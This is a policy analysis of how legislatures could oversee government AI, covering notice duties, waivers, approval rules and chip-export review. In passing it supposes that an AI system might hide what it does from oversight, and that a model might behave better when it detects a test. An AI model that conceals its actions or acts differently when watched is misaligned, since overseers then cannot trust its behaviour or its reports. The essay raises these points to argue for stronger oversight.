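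The general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed is broad enough to include a major new AI system for intelligence analysis. In practice, an agency can decide that a tool for summarizing intercepted messages is ordinary office software. The agency could then gradually come to depend on it without reaching a specific point at which it had to notify the committees. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed a new statute for high-risk AI partly because existing reporting laws do not cover all of its uses.

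Congress had sensible reasons to tie notice requirements to operations. An operation has a date, it can start a war or kill people, and officials know when they have ordered one. The committees can also ask about what the notices leave out. Agencies must give the intelligence committees any material on a covert action that those committees request, and the defense committees can ask questions at every quarterly briefing. A committee notified of a strike, for example, can ask whether AI chose the target.

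Members of other committees get much less information. Raskin and Garcia, who had to ask the president about the school strike, sit on the House judiciary and oversight committees. Neither committee receives anything under the notification statutes.

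## Proposed duties to notify, and who could lawfully be told

Under current US law, Congress is told about operations and weapons, and about AI only when it plays a part in one of them. Three proposals would require notice because of the AI system itself. Deeks, who was deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, would require the president's signature for each high-risk system. A Senate bill would require notice when the Pentagon waives human supervision of a weapon. A group of researchers in India and the United States would require governments to report within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon. They also compared the legislatures that might receive such a report and concluded that the law would impede reporting to nearly all of them.

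### A presidential signature for high-risk AI

Deeks points out that when a national security agency deploys an unsafe AI system, much of the damage falls on the government itself. The system could wreck a diplomatic effort or provoke another country into retaliating. Covert action carries similar risks, which Congress addressed by requiring the president to sign a finding and report it to a few members.

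Her statute would do the same for AI. Before authorizing a high-risk tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination" that briefly described the tool and named the agencies allowed to use it. The president would also have to conclude that the tool was necessary for national security, that its use would be legal, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Certain committees would get notice soon after the signature, and the president would then have to keep them informed about how agencies used the tool, including any significant failures or changes. Deeks suggests that Congress might also forbid high-risk uses that are likely to influence American politics or public opinion, such as a deepfake made for foreigners that would probably reach voters at home.

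She gives four examples of high-risk tools: those that could start a war or use nuclear weapons on their own, those that could use physical force on their own, those that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, and those whose discovery might cause dangerous tension with other countries. Under her general test, a tool would count as high-risk if it posed a significant risk of loss of life, or if its disclosure could foreseeably seriously damage diplomatic or military relations.

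Maven does not clearly match any of the examples, because a person approves each strike. But it helps to choose 13,000 targets, so it plainly carries a risk of loss of life, which is the general test. Congress would have to decide whether the examples or the test should govern. The test is more useful for oversight, though it might also cover software that schedules helicopter maintenance, where a mistake can kill a crew.

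Deeks intends the statute for uses that existing reporting laws do not cover, which leaves another gap. The Pentagon must already report some cyberattacks within 48 hours, but the notice need not mention AI. If that notice counted as covering the use, the president would not have to make a determination when an AI agent carried out such an attack. Congress could close the gap by exempting a use only if the notice required by existing law describes the AI.

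Her proposal has a weaker timing requirement than the covert action statute. Committees normally learn of a covert action before it begins, but under her proposal the agency could start using the tool on the day the president signs. Her essay also doesn't adopt the deadline in the War Powers Resolution, which requires the president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 or 90 days unless Congress authorizes them to stay. According to Patel, her 2025 book also proposes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control and a Joint Committee on AI. A joint committee might help with operations that now go to either the defense or the intelligence committees, depending on who runs them.

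Requiring the president's own signature makes one elected person accountable, but a president has time to consider only a limited number of tools. As a fallback, Deeks would let cabinet-level officials sign for their own agencies. Whoever signs, the most dependable benefit may be legal review within the executive branch. Several administrations have had lawyers from different agencies review draft covert action findings together, and Deeks expects her statute would lead to something similar for AI. That review would be useful even if the committees ignored the notices. The notices might not teach the committees much, since they would contain only brief descriptions, and Patel asks whether members would need case studies or simulations to understand how these systems work.

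### Waivers and error rates

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) on March 17, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using AI to monitor or target people in the United States without a legal basis specific to them, and using autonomous weapons for lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

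A summary from Senator Slotkin's office presents all three as prohibitions, because some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". But the bill lets the secretary of defense waive the rule on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to issue the waiver personally and certify to the defense committees in writing that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require it, and that the system is no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result the commander did not intend. The comparison would use the operators' documented error rate in equivalent work under equivalent conditions.

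The secretary would have five days to notify Congress of a waiver to develop a weapon or put it into use. The same deadline would apply if a later modification substantially changed the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures. This would cover many of the kinds of gradual changes that went unreported with Maven, although Maven is not a weapon and would fall outside the bill.

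Each notice would have to give the reasons for the waiver, its expected duration, the place and period of use, the test results, and the procedures for switching the system off. The Pentagon's 48-hour notices on cyber operations have no required contents, so this would be a large improvement. The notice would also have to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. Members outside the cleared committees, such as Raskin and Garcia, could therefore read at least part of it.

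The error-rate test is a good idea but would be hard to carry out. It requires measurements of how often trained operators make the same kind of mistake, and a department that wanted a waiver could choose a comparison that favors the system. Low error rates also take a lot of testing to prove. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 realistic trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

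Even an honestly reported error rate does not show how many mistakes a system would make, because that also depends on how many targets it handles. Suppose a trained crew handles 40 targets a day and misjudges 5% of them, or two a day. A system that misjudges 4% would pass the test, but if it handled 1,000 targets a day, it would make 40 mistakes. A committee would need the expected number of engagements as well as the error rate, and the bill does not list that number among the required contents.

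A more basic drafting problem is that the bill, read literally, requires the certification and test results even for a waiver that lets development begin, when there may be nothing to test yet. Congress could fix this by requiring a testing plan at that stage and test results before the weapon goes into use.

A waiver is needed only if human judgment falls below the "appropriate" level, and the bill doesn't define that level. The word comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which, as Patel notes, gives no guidance on what is appropriate or who decides. If officials decided that a weapon had appropriate human supervision, they would need no waiver and would send no notice.

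The bill would also require all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the directive as it stood on January 25, 2023. This clause could matter more than the waivers, because the Pentagon can now rewrite the directive at any time, and President Trump has ordered it to do so. Under the bill, the 2023 text would bind the department until Congress changed the law. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

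### Seventy-two hours for cyber weapons

Malik and colleagues propose a duty to notify that any democracy could adopt without a treaty. A government would have to notify a legislative body with a legal right to see classified information within 72 hours of authorizing an offensive cyber system. The duty would apply to systems that can begin operations without a person approving each one and that might affect civilian infrastructure.

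In the notice, the government would confirm that it had established who deployed and commanded the system, and that someone had assessed proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military gain. The government would also have to identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. The oversight body could later publish a summary with the secrets removed.

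The oversight body could hold a closed session to question the technical staff who did the internal review, because a written notice is easy to fill with reassuring phrases. It could ask whether they had read the authorization record, what they weighed in judging proportionality, and how senior their approver was. The paper argues that false testimony is hard to keep consistent over several rounds, and that the effort would burden officials more than failing to notify.

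If that is right, officials with something to hide would not notify anyone. The design therefore depends on its backstop, a separate report that would be required if officials failed to notify. The paper doesn't explain who would file this report or how anyone would discover the failure. The authors also concede that closed questioning is police-patrol oversight, which legislators tend to neglect. They hope a dated notice would make the work manageable, but they know of no direct test of this.

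The paper's historical cases do little to support a notification law. It examines Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, along with the Russian malware NotPetya and the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon, and finds no legislative review of any of them. A notification law would have achieved little in Russia or China, whose legislatures do not meaningfully supervise their security services. For Stuxnet, which the paper attributes to the United States and Israel, the evidence that no congressional committee was told beforehand comes from journalists' reconstructions. If Stuxnet was a covert action, the law required notice to at least the Gang of Eight, and the public would not necessarily know that notice had been given.

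The last row of this table applies the three designs to the attack on a foreign naval base described earlier, in which an AI agent disables fuel pumps on January 4, 2027.

| | AI Determination | Waiver notice | 72-hour notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The president approves a high-risk AI tool | The defense secretary waives the human-judgment rule for an autonomous weapon, or the weapon changes substantially | A government authorizes an autonomous offensive cyber system |
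| Deadline | "A short period" after signature | Five days after the waiver or change | 72 hours after authorization |
| Recipient | Certain congressional committees | Congress | An oversight body with legal access to secrets |
| Effect of not signing or notifying | The president may not authorize the tool | Lethal use stays illegal | A separate report, with no named author |
| Naval base attack | Covered, unless an existing notice is enough | Not covered, because the attack is not lethal | Covered only if it might affect civilian infrastructure |

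The 72-hour notice would sometimes be due later than the one US law already requires. If officials authorized the attack on December 28, they would have to notify the committee by December 31, while members could still object. If they authorized it on January 4, they would have until January 7. The existing notice for sensitive cyber operations, where it applies, would be due on January 6.

### Six oversight bodies and what they may hear

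Malik and colleagues scored six oversight bodies on whether they have a legal right to see secret information, can compel evidence, meet in private, publish findings, and have a remit that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six have both legal access and closed meetings. But Malik and colleagues note that this access may not cover the notice they propose, which would always concern a particular operation that is about to start or already under way. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude such operations.

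They explain the pattern as a bargain. Governments agreed to show legislators secrets in return for a promise not to second-guess operations in progress. In their reading, these are the barriers:

| Body | Barrier |
| --- | --- |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | May not examine an ongoing operation |
| Australian Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | May not review particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
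| French parliamentary delegation on intelligence | May not receive information on current operations or the government's instructions about them |
| German parliamentary control panel | Supervises three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units; the government can also refuse information to protect the core of executive decision-making |
| Indian Standing Committee on Defence | Has no legal right to classified briefings |
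| US intelligence committees | None for covert action; military cyber operations go to the defense committees |

The paper concludes that at most one of the six, the pair of US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive a 72-hour notice today.

That claim is too strong for Britain. Under the UK Parliament's *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the committee may look into an operational matter if it and the prime minister agree that the matter is of significant national interest and not part of an ongoing operation. But the paper omits two other routes in the Act. The prime minister can ask the committee to consider a matter, and the committee can consider information that an intelligence agency or government department volunteers. Neither route excludes ongoing operations, so British ministers could already send the committee a 72-hour notice without changing the law.

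Parliament could not rely on voluntary notice, because a minister can stop giving it. If a new statute required the notice, it would no longer be voluntary, so Parliament would have to amend the Act as well. The prime minister can also have material removed from the committee's public reports, although each report must state whether anything has been removed.

The committee's remit is less of a problem. According to the Act's explanatory notes, a memorandum with the prime minister can extend it beyond the three main intelligence agencies, for instance to Defence Intelligence. The paper reports that a 2020 revision added the National Cyber Force, which would probably run an attack of this kind.

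Australia's intelligence committee faces more barriers than the paper lists. Parliament of Australia's *Functions of the Committee*, which reproduces the law as of June 2022, confirms the ban on reviewing particular operations. The law also bars the committee from reviewing agencies' operational methods, or any activity that does not affect an Australian. An attack on a foreign naval base could easily fall under all three exclusions, so lifting only the first would not let the committee review it. The committee gained an indirect route in December 2025, when the *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025* became law and allowed it to ask the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security to inquire into certain operational activities.

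The paper also leaves out a second Australian committee, the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence, which dates from March 13, 2026. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Parliament passes legislation to establish Defence committee* (2026), it can receive classified information. Its functions include examining and being "appraised of" wars and warlike operations, including ongoing ones (Parliament of Australia, *Role of the Committee*).

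*Defence Amendment (Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence) Bill 2025*, the Australian Parliamentary Library's guide to the bill that created the committee, describes some tight limits. The government holds a majority of the seats, and the committee cannot require anyone to disclose protected information unless a minister authorizes it. The intelligence committee keeps general oversight of the Australian Signals Directorate, which would carry out a cyberattack, but the defense committee may ask the directorate's head for a briefing on matters related to its own work.

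The defense committee also may not do anything within the intelligence committee's functions. Those functions do not include reviewing particular operations, so this rule arguably would not stop the defense committee from reviewing one. If a minister agreed, the defense committee could probably hear about an AI cyberattack during a war. In Australia, as in Britain, the law lets a willing government tell legislators more than the paper suggests, but legislators still have no right to demand that it do so.

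The French barrier would be the hardest to work around, because the government's instructions about an operation are exactly what a notice would report. The German barrier arises partly because the paper examines Germany's intelligence panel and not the German parliament's defense committee, even though it uses a defense committee for India. The paper acknowledges that nobody has applied the French or German provisions to a military cyber operation, and that a specialist might read the German panel's remit differently.

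India would need a legal basis for giving notice, which the other countries already have. Its 31-member defense committee oversees the defense ministry but gets classified briefings only if the government offers them. A duty to notify would require clearances, secure rooms and rules on what members may repeat.

### Canada's temporary deferral

The paper takes its model for reform from Canada, which was not one of the six. Under Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017), a committee of senators and members of the House of Commons may review any activity of a government department that relates to national security. A minister can delay a review only if the activity is an ongoing operation and the minister determines that the review would injure national security, and the minister must give the committee reasons. Once the danger has passed, or the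 minister learns that the operation is over, the minister must tell the committee it can go ahead.

Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify an oversight body by sending it the authorization record within 72 hours, regardless of what the law otherwise excluded. The minister could postpone a full review until the operation ended, but would have to give reasons. This is probably the best idea in the paper, because it separates knowing that an operation exists from investigating it. Officials would keep their freedom to act, and someone outside the executive would hold a dated copy of what they had approved.

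The Canadian Act gives the committee less access than the paper describes. Besides postponing a review, a minister may withhold "special operational information" if disclosing it would injure national security, and this power does not expire when the operation ends. A postponed review could therefore begin and still lack the most important documents. The committee also has no right to cabinet secrets, so if ministers approved an operation in cabinet, the committee might never see the record of their decision.

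The minister's decision on either point is final. The committee may not challenge it in court, though it can record its dissatisfaction in a report. It is not legally a committee of Parliament. The government appoints its members on the prime minister's recommendation and can remove them.

One Canadian safeguard is worth copying unchanged. The committee's annual report must state how many times ministers postponed a review or refused information. The prime minister can order secrets removed from the report, but the published version must indicate how much was changed and why. These rules would make a sudden rise in postponements hard to hide.

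AI would strain the Canadian model's provision for postponing review. An agent that sits in a foreign network and acts when an opportunity arises might be "ongoing" for years, and the minister could postpone the review for as long as it stayed there. One remedy would be a time limit like the 180-day limit on Gang of Eight secrecy in the US covert action statute. A postponement would then expire unless the minister renewed it with fresh reasons.

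### How far to trust the comparison

The authors themselves scored the six bodies. To check their scores, they gave the same task to three separate runs of a large language model that had no access to the paper. They added a sixth question, on whether each body may lawfully receive material about a specific current or planned operation.

The three runs gave identical answers on 30 of 36 points. Their overall Fleiss' kappa was 0.82, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed poorly on which bodies can compel evidence, with a kappa of 0.24. Their answers matched the authors' own scores exactly only 53% of the time, but were within one step 94% of the time. On the added question, all three runs answered yes for the United States, partly for Germany and no for the other four.

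This is good evidence that the result is repeatable but weak evidence that it is correct. Runs of one model share the same training, so they can all make the same mistake. They may have done so on Britain, where all three answered no even though the Act allows the committee to consider information that the government volunteers about any operation. The paper acknowledges that the exercise cannot replace a second human coder. Short opinions from a lawyer in each of the six countries would be better still and would not cost much.

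The paper makes a plainer error about the United States. It counts only the quarterly briefings on military cyber operations and omits the 48-hour notices that the U.S. Code also requires, even though it quotes from the law authorizing these operations, which expressly preserves the duty to report sensitive ones.

They would have Congress amend the law on quarterly briefings. Given the correction, the 48-hour rule for sensitive operations is a better place to start, because it already applies to individual operations. Congress could start the 48-hour period when an operation is authorized, remove the exception for openly acknowledged wars, and specify what the notice must contain, including whether the system chose its own targets. The comparison should also include the defense committees, because they already lawfully receive notices about individual operations.

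### Secrecy, defensive tools and missing findings

Governments will object that any new notice puts operations at risk. Malik and colleagues answer that the notice they propose would contain only confirmations and conclusions, not the evidence behind them. But their Canadian-style reform would require handing over the authorization record itself, which is far more sensitive. One way to reconcile the two would be to send the short notice at once and have the department seal the full record until the postponement ends.

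Legislators can keep secrets if the law gives them reason to. Members of the Canadian committee need a security clearance and cannot claim parliamentary privilege if they leak, so prosecutors could use even a speech in Parliament as evidence against them. The Australian bill set a penalty of up to five years in prison for members of the defense committee who improperly disclose its information. US law leaves it to the defense committees to make sure their own procedures protect what the Pentagon sends them.

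Publishing a summary is riskier than briefing a committee. Even a vague statement that a country had just authorized an autonomous cyber operation might lead an enemy to search its own networks, so publication should wait until the operation is over. Secrets shared by allies are a harder problem, which the paper doesn't address. Australia's intelligence committee is not allowed to review information from a foreign government without that government's consent. If two countries ran an operation together, each could cite the other's secrets as a reason not to tell its own legislature about it.

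Officials might also hesitate to use AI to defend their own networks if they had to report each use to the legislature. The paper therefore exempts purely defensive tools, but agencies could then avoid reporting offensive tools by labeling them defensive. A defensive agent that follows an intruder back to a foreign server and disables it there behaves much like an offensive one. The existing US rule is better because it covers risky operations meant to affect a foreign country or terrorist group, whether they are offensive or defensive. Congress widened the defensive part in 2019. The rule doesn't require notice for software that only blocks attacks at home.

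The paper's main concern is that the executive may never make the finding that triggers the duty. In the basic design, a government must notify only after it has established for itself who is responsible for the system as its commander. Officials could decline to make that finding, even in good faith, because the law is unsettled. The paper cites a 2004 ruling by the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that a commander's awareness of some risk of crimes, however low, was not enough for liability. The International Criminal Court applies a broader standard to military commanders, but it is unclear how the court would treat software that acts too fast to give any warning.

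The proposed remedy is to attach the duty to the authorization, which an operation can hardly proceed without. Deeks and Slotkin go further and would make the use itself unlawful until the responsible official has signed. An official who skipped the paperwork would break the law under their rules, but might have no duty to notify under the 72-hour rule as first described.

A defense secretary could still get around the 72-hour rule with a broad authorization, approving a family of agents for a year of operations against one country and sending a single notice. Slotkin's requirement of a new notice after any substantial change in algorithms, missions or targets would help, and it could be added to either of the other designs.

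In all three designs, the executive also decides whether the rule covers a system. A statute could require each department to keep a list of the systems it considered and decided not to report, with a reason for each. The department would send the committee the total every year, much as Canada counts postponed reviews. A committee that received no notices in a year but learned of 40 such decisions would have good reason to ask for the list.

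## Requiring the legislature's approval before deployment

A committee that learns of an AI system in time may still be unable to stop it. Under a notification duty, the executive tells the legislature and can then proceed. A waiting period adds a delay, often 30 days, in which members can object before the use begins. Prior approval forbids a use until the legislature has authorized it. Legislators might receive the same file under all three rules, but a busy legislature doesn't act on most of the files it receives. If it doesn't act, the use can go ahead under the first two rules but not under prior approval.

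Deeks, Slotkin, and Malik and colleagues propose forms of notice. In May 2026, O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed requiring prior approval for the uses of AI that a president could most easily abuse.

### How O'Keefe's rule would work

The plan has seven steps:

1. Congress names a set of "Protected Use Cases", meaning areas of government work that need extra oversight.
2. A statute forbids AI in those areas unless a later law allows it.
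3. The same statute exempts "narrow" AI systems, which do one limited job, and all testing and development.
4. Agencies build and test prototypes with a generous budget. They brief the relevant committees as they go and ask which tests members want to see.
5. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal for one system. It covers the underlying models, the safeguards, the test results, who may use the system and for what, and which later modifications need no new vote.
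6. After negotiation, Congress passes an ordinary law that permits that system on stated terms. The prohibition still applies to every other system.
7. Federal employees who willfully break the prohibition face civil and criminal penalties, and so do vendors who willfully help them.

O'Keefe would require legislative approval for uses that threaten the constitutional order and are hard to remedy afterwards. The candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. A hypothetical system combines data the government already holds lawfully, such as camera footage and mortgage applications, looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could use it against opponents and spare allies, and defendants rarely prove that prosecutors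 singled them out.

Under that list, Maven would not need approval because it finds targets abroad, and neither would software that makes decisions about benefits. But O'Keefe ends with a broader test of whether a function threatens to deprive people of life, liberty or property. That test could cover both, so Congress would have to decide whether it wanted a rule against political repression or one for dangerous government AI in general.

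The exemption for narrow AI fits only the first of those aims. O'Keefe justifies it by arguing that narrow systems are unlikely to replace officials on a destabilizing scale. That may be true, but the exemption would also cover narrow systems like the Dutch model that scored parents partly by nationality.

The testing exemption is necessary, since an agency can't propose a system it has never built. It is also the easiest way around the rule, because a trial on live cases looks a lot like deployment. O'Keefe considers this a manageable drafting problem. One solution would be to keep test results out of real case files and away from anyone who makes decisions about real people.

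The penalties may be weaker than they look. O'Keefe compares them to the criminal penalties in the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated. Nobody is known to have been convicted under that Act. The Justice Department would also have to bring the cases, and it might itself be using the illegal system. Vendors probably have more to fear, since a company may still be in business when the next administration takes office.

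### The argument for approval

O'Keefe first argues that the soldiers and civil servants who now do the government's work don't all share the president's aims. They also have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have good reasons to refuse an unlawful order.

Staff objections often fail to stop unlawful policies, and staff can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years despite a warning from government lawyers. But the lawyers left written advice that a later inquiry could find, which might not have existed if software had done the whole job.

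AI could remove the check. An agency could commission a system that always obeys, has no fear of prosecution and hides what it does. Such a system could do more damage than a single bad official because it might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

Developers don't have to build AI that way. They already train models to refuse some requests, and O'Keefe has argued elsewhere for government AI that follows the law. Good logs could also make software easier to audit than a conversation between two officials. But the agency that orders a system has a lot of influence over what it refuses and logs. When Anthropic asked for two limits of its own, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

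Congress could write such limits into law, and O'Keefe thinks it should. But rules written in advance leave gaps, and a capable AI would be good at finding them. AI companies have the same problem, so they give their models a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise rely on something like good character, which a statute can't usefully define.

But an approval law also sets rules in advance. Congress would vote before the system had met most of the situations it would face, so the law's conditions would have gaps. They would probably have fewer gaps than a general statute, because members would be writing them for one system whose test results they had seen, but that advantage would shrink each time the vendor updated the model.

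O'Keefe's last premise is that a specific system is easier to judge than AI in general. The analogy is to Senate confirmation hearings, in which senators assess a nominee's record and temperament without formally defining either. But confirmation votes now tend to follow party lines, and a nominee usually has a record of several decades, while a new AI model may have only a few months of use to examine. A model might also behave better in a test than in use if it can tell that it is being tested.

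An AI system is much easier to assess than a candidate for attorney general in one respect, because staff can run controlled tests on it that they can't run on a person. They could give the prosecution system 10,000 invented cases, change only the suspect's political party in half of them, and count how often the recommendation changed.

### Why the default matters

Many statutes once gave the executive a power but let one or both chambers of Congress cancel its use with a resolution that did not need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended this "legislative veto" in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House of Representatives, acting alone, had overturned an executive decision to let Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal position only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting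 it to the president.

Congress normally has to pass a law to block a president's action. If the president vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override the veto. Under an approval rule, the president needs Congress to pass a law before acting, and cannot use the veto to get one.

If all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote, the numbers are:

| Rule | If Congress does nothing | Votes needed to stop a determined president |
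| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The use continues | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, probably after the use has begun |
| Notice with a waiting period | The use begins when the period ends | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, before the period ends |
| Prior approval | The use stays illegal | 218 in the House or 51 in the Senate |

Suppose a president wants to deploy the prosecution system, and the House opposes it by 250 to 185 and the Senate by 58 to 42. Under a waiting-period rule, both chambers pass a resolution to block it, and the president vetoes the resolution. The House is 40 votes short of an override and the Senate nine short, so the system goes into use despite majority opposition in both chambers. Under an approval rule, the same members can stop the deployment by voting down the president's bill to authorize it.

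Now suppose the Senate supports the system by 70 to 30 and the House opposes it by 220 to 215. A resolution to block the system fails in the Senate, so no veto is necessary. Under an approval rule, the 220 representatives who oppose the system can stop it.

In 1986, Congress voted to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, by 73 to 22 in the Senate and 356 to 62 in the House. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the sale to win support. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override, one vote short, and the sale went ahead. The threat of a block won a concession, but if the sale had required Congress's approval, the original votes would have stopped it.

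An approval rule can also give a minority too much power. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so 41 senators could keep a system out of use even if every other member of Congress wanted it. O'Keefe proposes ordinary legislation, which would leave that obstacle in place. Congress could remove it by guaranteeing each proposal a simple-majority vote within a fixed time. This would also prevent party leaders and committee chairs from blocking a proposal by not scheduling it.

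A president would probably veto the statute that created the prohibition, so its supporters would still need either two-thirds majorities to override the veto or a president willing to bind the office. Once Congress has approved a system permanently, withdrawing permission would also take a new law, which the president could veto. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky systems, but the reasoning behind the proposal supports them for all systems. If each approval lapsed after two years, say, the executive would have to keep persuading Congress to renew it.

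*Chadha* also rules out letting the intelligence committees approve secret systems on behalf of Congress, because a committee can't exercise a legally binding veto any more than a single chamber can. The whole Congress would have to vote on a system that most members know little about. Intelligence spending provides a precedent. US intelligence agencies may spend money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized, and the amounts are in a classified schedule that members can read in a secure room. A similar schedule could describe an AI system, though few members might read it.

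The default matters less where the head of government has no veto. In Britain, some regulations need Parliament's approval, and others stand unless Parliament objects. The House of Commons last annulled one of the latter in 1979. A government with a majority would win most votes under either rule, but a compulsory vote at least makes ministers defend the regulation in public.

### Thirty days to review a chip sale

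The AI OVERWATCH Act shows how Congress might draft a waiting period. It deals with American companies' chip sales to China and other rivals, but a similar procedure would work for the government's own deployment of AI.

The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar the Commerce Department from approving an export license for advanced AI chips until 30 days after it had sent the application to two committees. The department would have to state the number of chips, the buyer and the license conditions. It would also have to certify that it could verify and enforce a ban on the buyer helping a foreign military or intelligence service, and supply the supporting analysis. The file would include a technical assessment and any alternative assessment by the Director of National Intelligence.

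The notices that Congress receives about military operations don't include the underlying analysis or any competing view. A requirement to attach both would be worth copying for government AI, whether or not the legislature must vote on deployment.

Congress could block a license by passing a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or a veto override. Special rules would speed up the votes, but the whole process would have to finish within the 30 days. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. Congress would therefore have to pass its resolution by about the 17th day to be sure it had time to override a veto. It could still pass an ordinary law later, but the chips might have left the country by then.

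The bill borrows this procedure from the rules on arms sales (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales since the 1970s, and none has ultimately stopped a sale. Most of the useful oversight happens before the formal notice. The State Department tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days ahead of that notice. Staff ask for classified briefings, and if a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally delays the notice until they have settled the matter.

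These holds have no legal force. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite one. Khawam doubts that the same habits would develop around chip exports, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes its purpose. The same problem applies to AI deployments, because a waiting period works well when both branches want to avoid a public fight, but an agency that expects to win has little reason to negotiate.

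In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve an amended version, which adds a ban on selling the most advanced chips to the listed countries, with no waivers. Khawam would prefer a review for these chips too, since a ban can stay in force through inertia long after the reasons for it are gone. O'Keefe's default prohibition has the same weakness, though it includes a regular way to lift the ban for one system at a time.

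The U.S. Senate's version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), keeps the 30-day wait and extends it to 60 days for applications that arrive between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away. But it gives Congress a weaker check on licenses, because the clause that delays a license doesn't provide for a resolution to block it. Congress could still pass a law against a sale, but it would have no special rules for bringing the bill to a vote.

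Senator Jim Banks, the bill's lead sponsor, then got the act into the Senate's defense bill. His summary of that text, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), lists certifications to Congress and an 18-month ban on exporting the best chips, but no blocking vote. On December 9, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the act was in the House's final version of the defense bill, which Congress was likely to pass within days. If the final text follows the Senate's, members will get useful information and some time to review it, but no new power to act on it.

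A bill that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed in August 2025 uses the opposite default. It would forbid each shipment of advanced AI chips to China, with narrow exceptions, until Congress passed a joint resolution allowing it, according to a summary on congress.wiki. The White House would need a majority in both chambers for each sale, so opponents could block a sale with a majority in either one.

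The constitutional case for approval rules is stronger for exports than for some government uses of AI. Khawam points out that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and that presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated that power. But the power over foreign commerce doesn't settle who chooses a prosecutor's software. O'Keefe relies instead on laws such as the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally forbids the use of regular troops to enforce domestic law unless Congress has expressly allowed it. Congress also creates and funds the agencies that would deploy the AI. A president would have the strongest case against approval rules for weapons and tactics in wartime, when the powers of a commander in chief are greatest.

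### Gridlock and speed

The history of the chip bill suggests how long approvals might take. An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate in 2025, but Congress dropped it from that year's defense bill after the White House and the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against it. The AI OVERWATCH Act followed that December and needed about a year to reach a final defense bill, despite its 42–2 vote in committee. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that the bill also gained support in November after allegations that an executive at one of Nvidia's partners had spied for China, which Beijing denies.

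The AI models an agency uses can change within a year. GenAI.mil went from one company's models to three companies' in about nine months. If Congress took a year to decide on each proposal, agencies would often get permission to use a model they no longer wanted.

O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a reasonable worry, but replies that early Congresses made detailed decisions, setting the exact number of troops and even their daily rations, and that automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous. The history shows that Congress can make such decisions, but not that it can make them on time. The danger of weak oversight is a reason to want a better Congress, but it does little to help an agency that has a working system and no vote scheduled.

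Better drafting could solve part of the problem. Congress could guarantee a vote and approve each system together with tests that any replacement model must pass. The agency could then change models without a new law if it first sent the test results to the committees. The yearly defense bill could include several approvals, but members would then find it hard to reject one system without delaying everything else in the bill.

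Emergencies need a separate rule, which O'Keefe does not provide. Arms sales law lets the president skip congressional review by declaring an emergency, and the Trump administration angered members of both parties when it used this power in 2019 for sales to Saudi Arabia. A safer rule would let an agency deploy a system immediately, but the permission would lapse unless Congress confirmed it, much as the War Powers Resolution does with hostilities.

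Germany has used a rule of this kind for its armed forces since 2005. The government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends troops on an armed mission abroad. If danger is imminent, it can send them first and ask afterwards, but it must end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. For small, low-risk missions the government circulates a request, and consent is automatic unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members ask for a debate within seven days. A similar simplified procedure for minor AI systems would reserve the full procedure for the few that need it. In the United States, a handful of members can't legally block anything by asking for a debate, but their request could move a system from the waiting-period list to the approval list if the statute set out both in advance.

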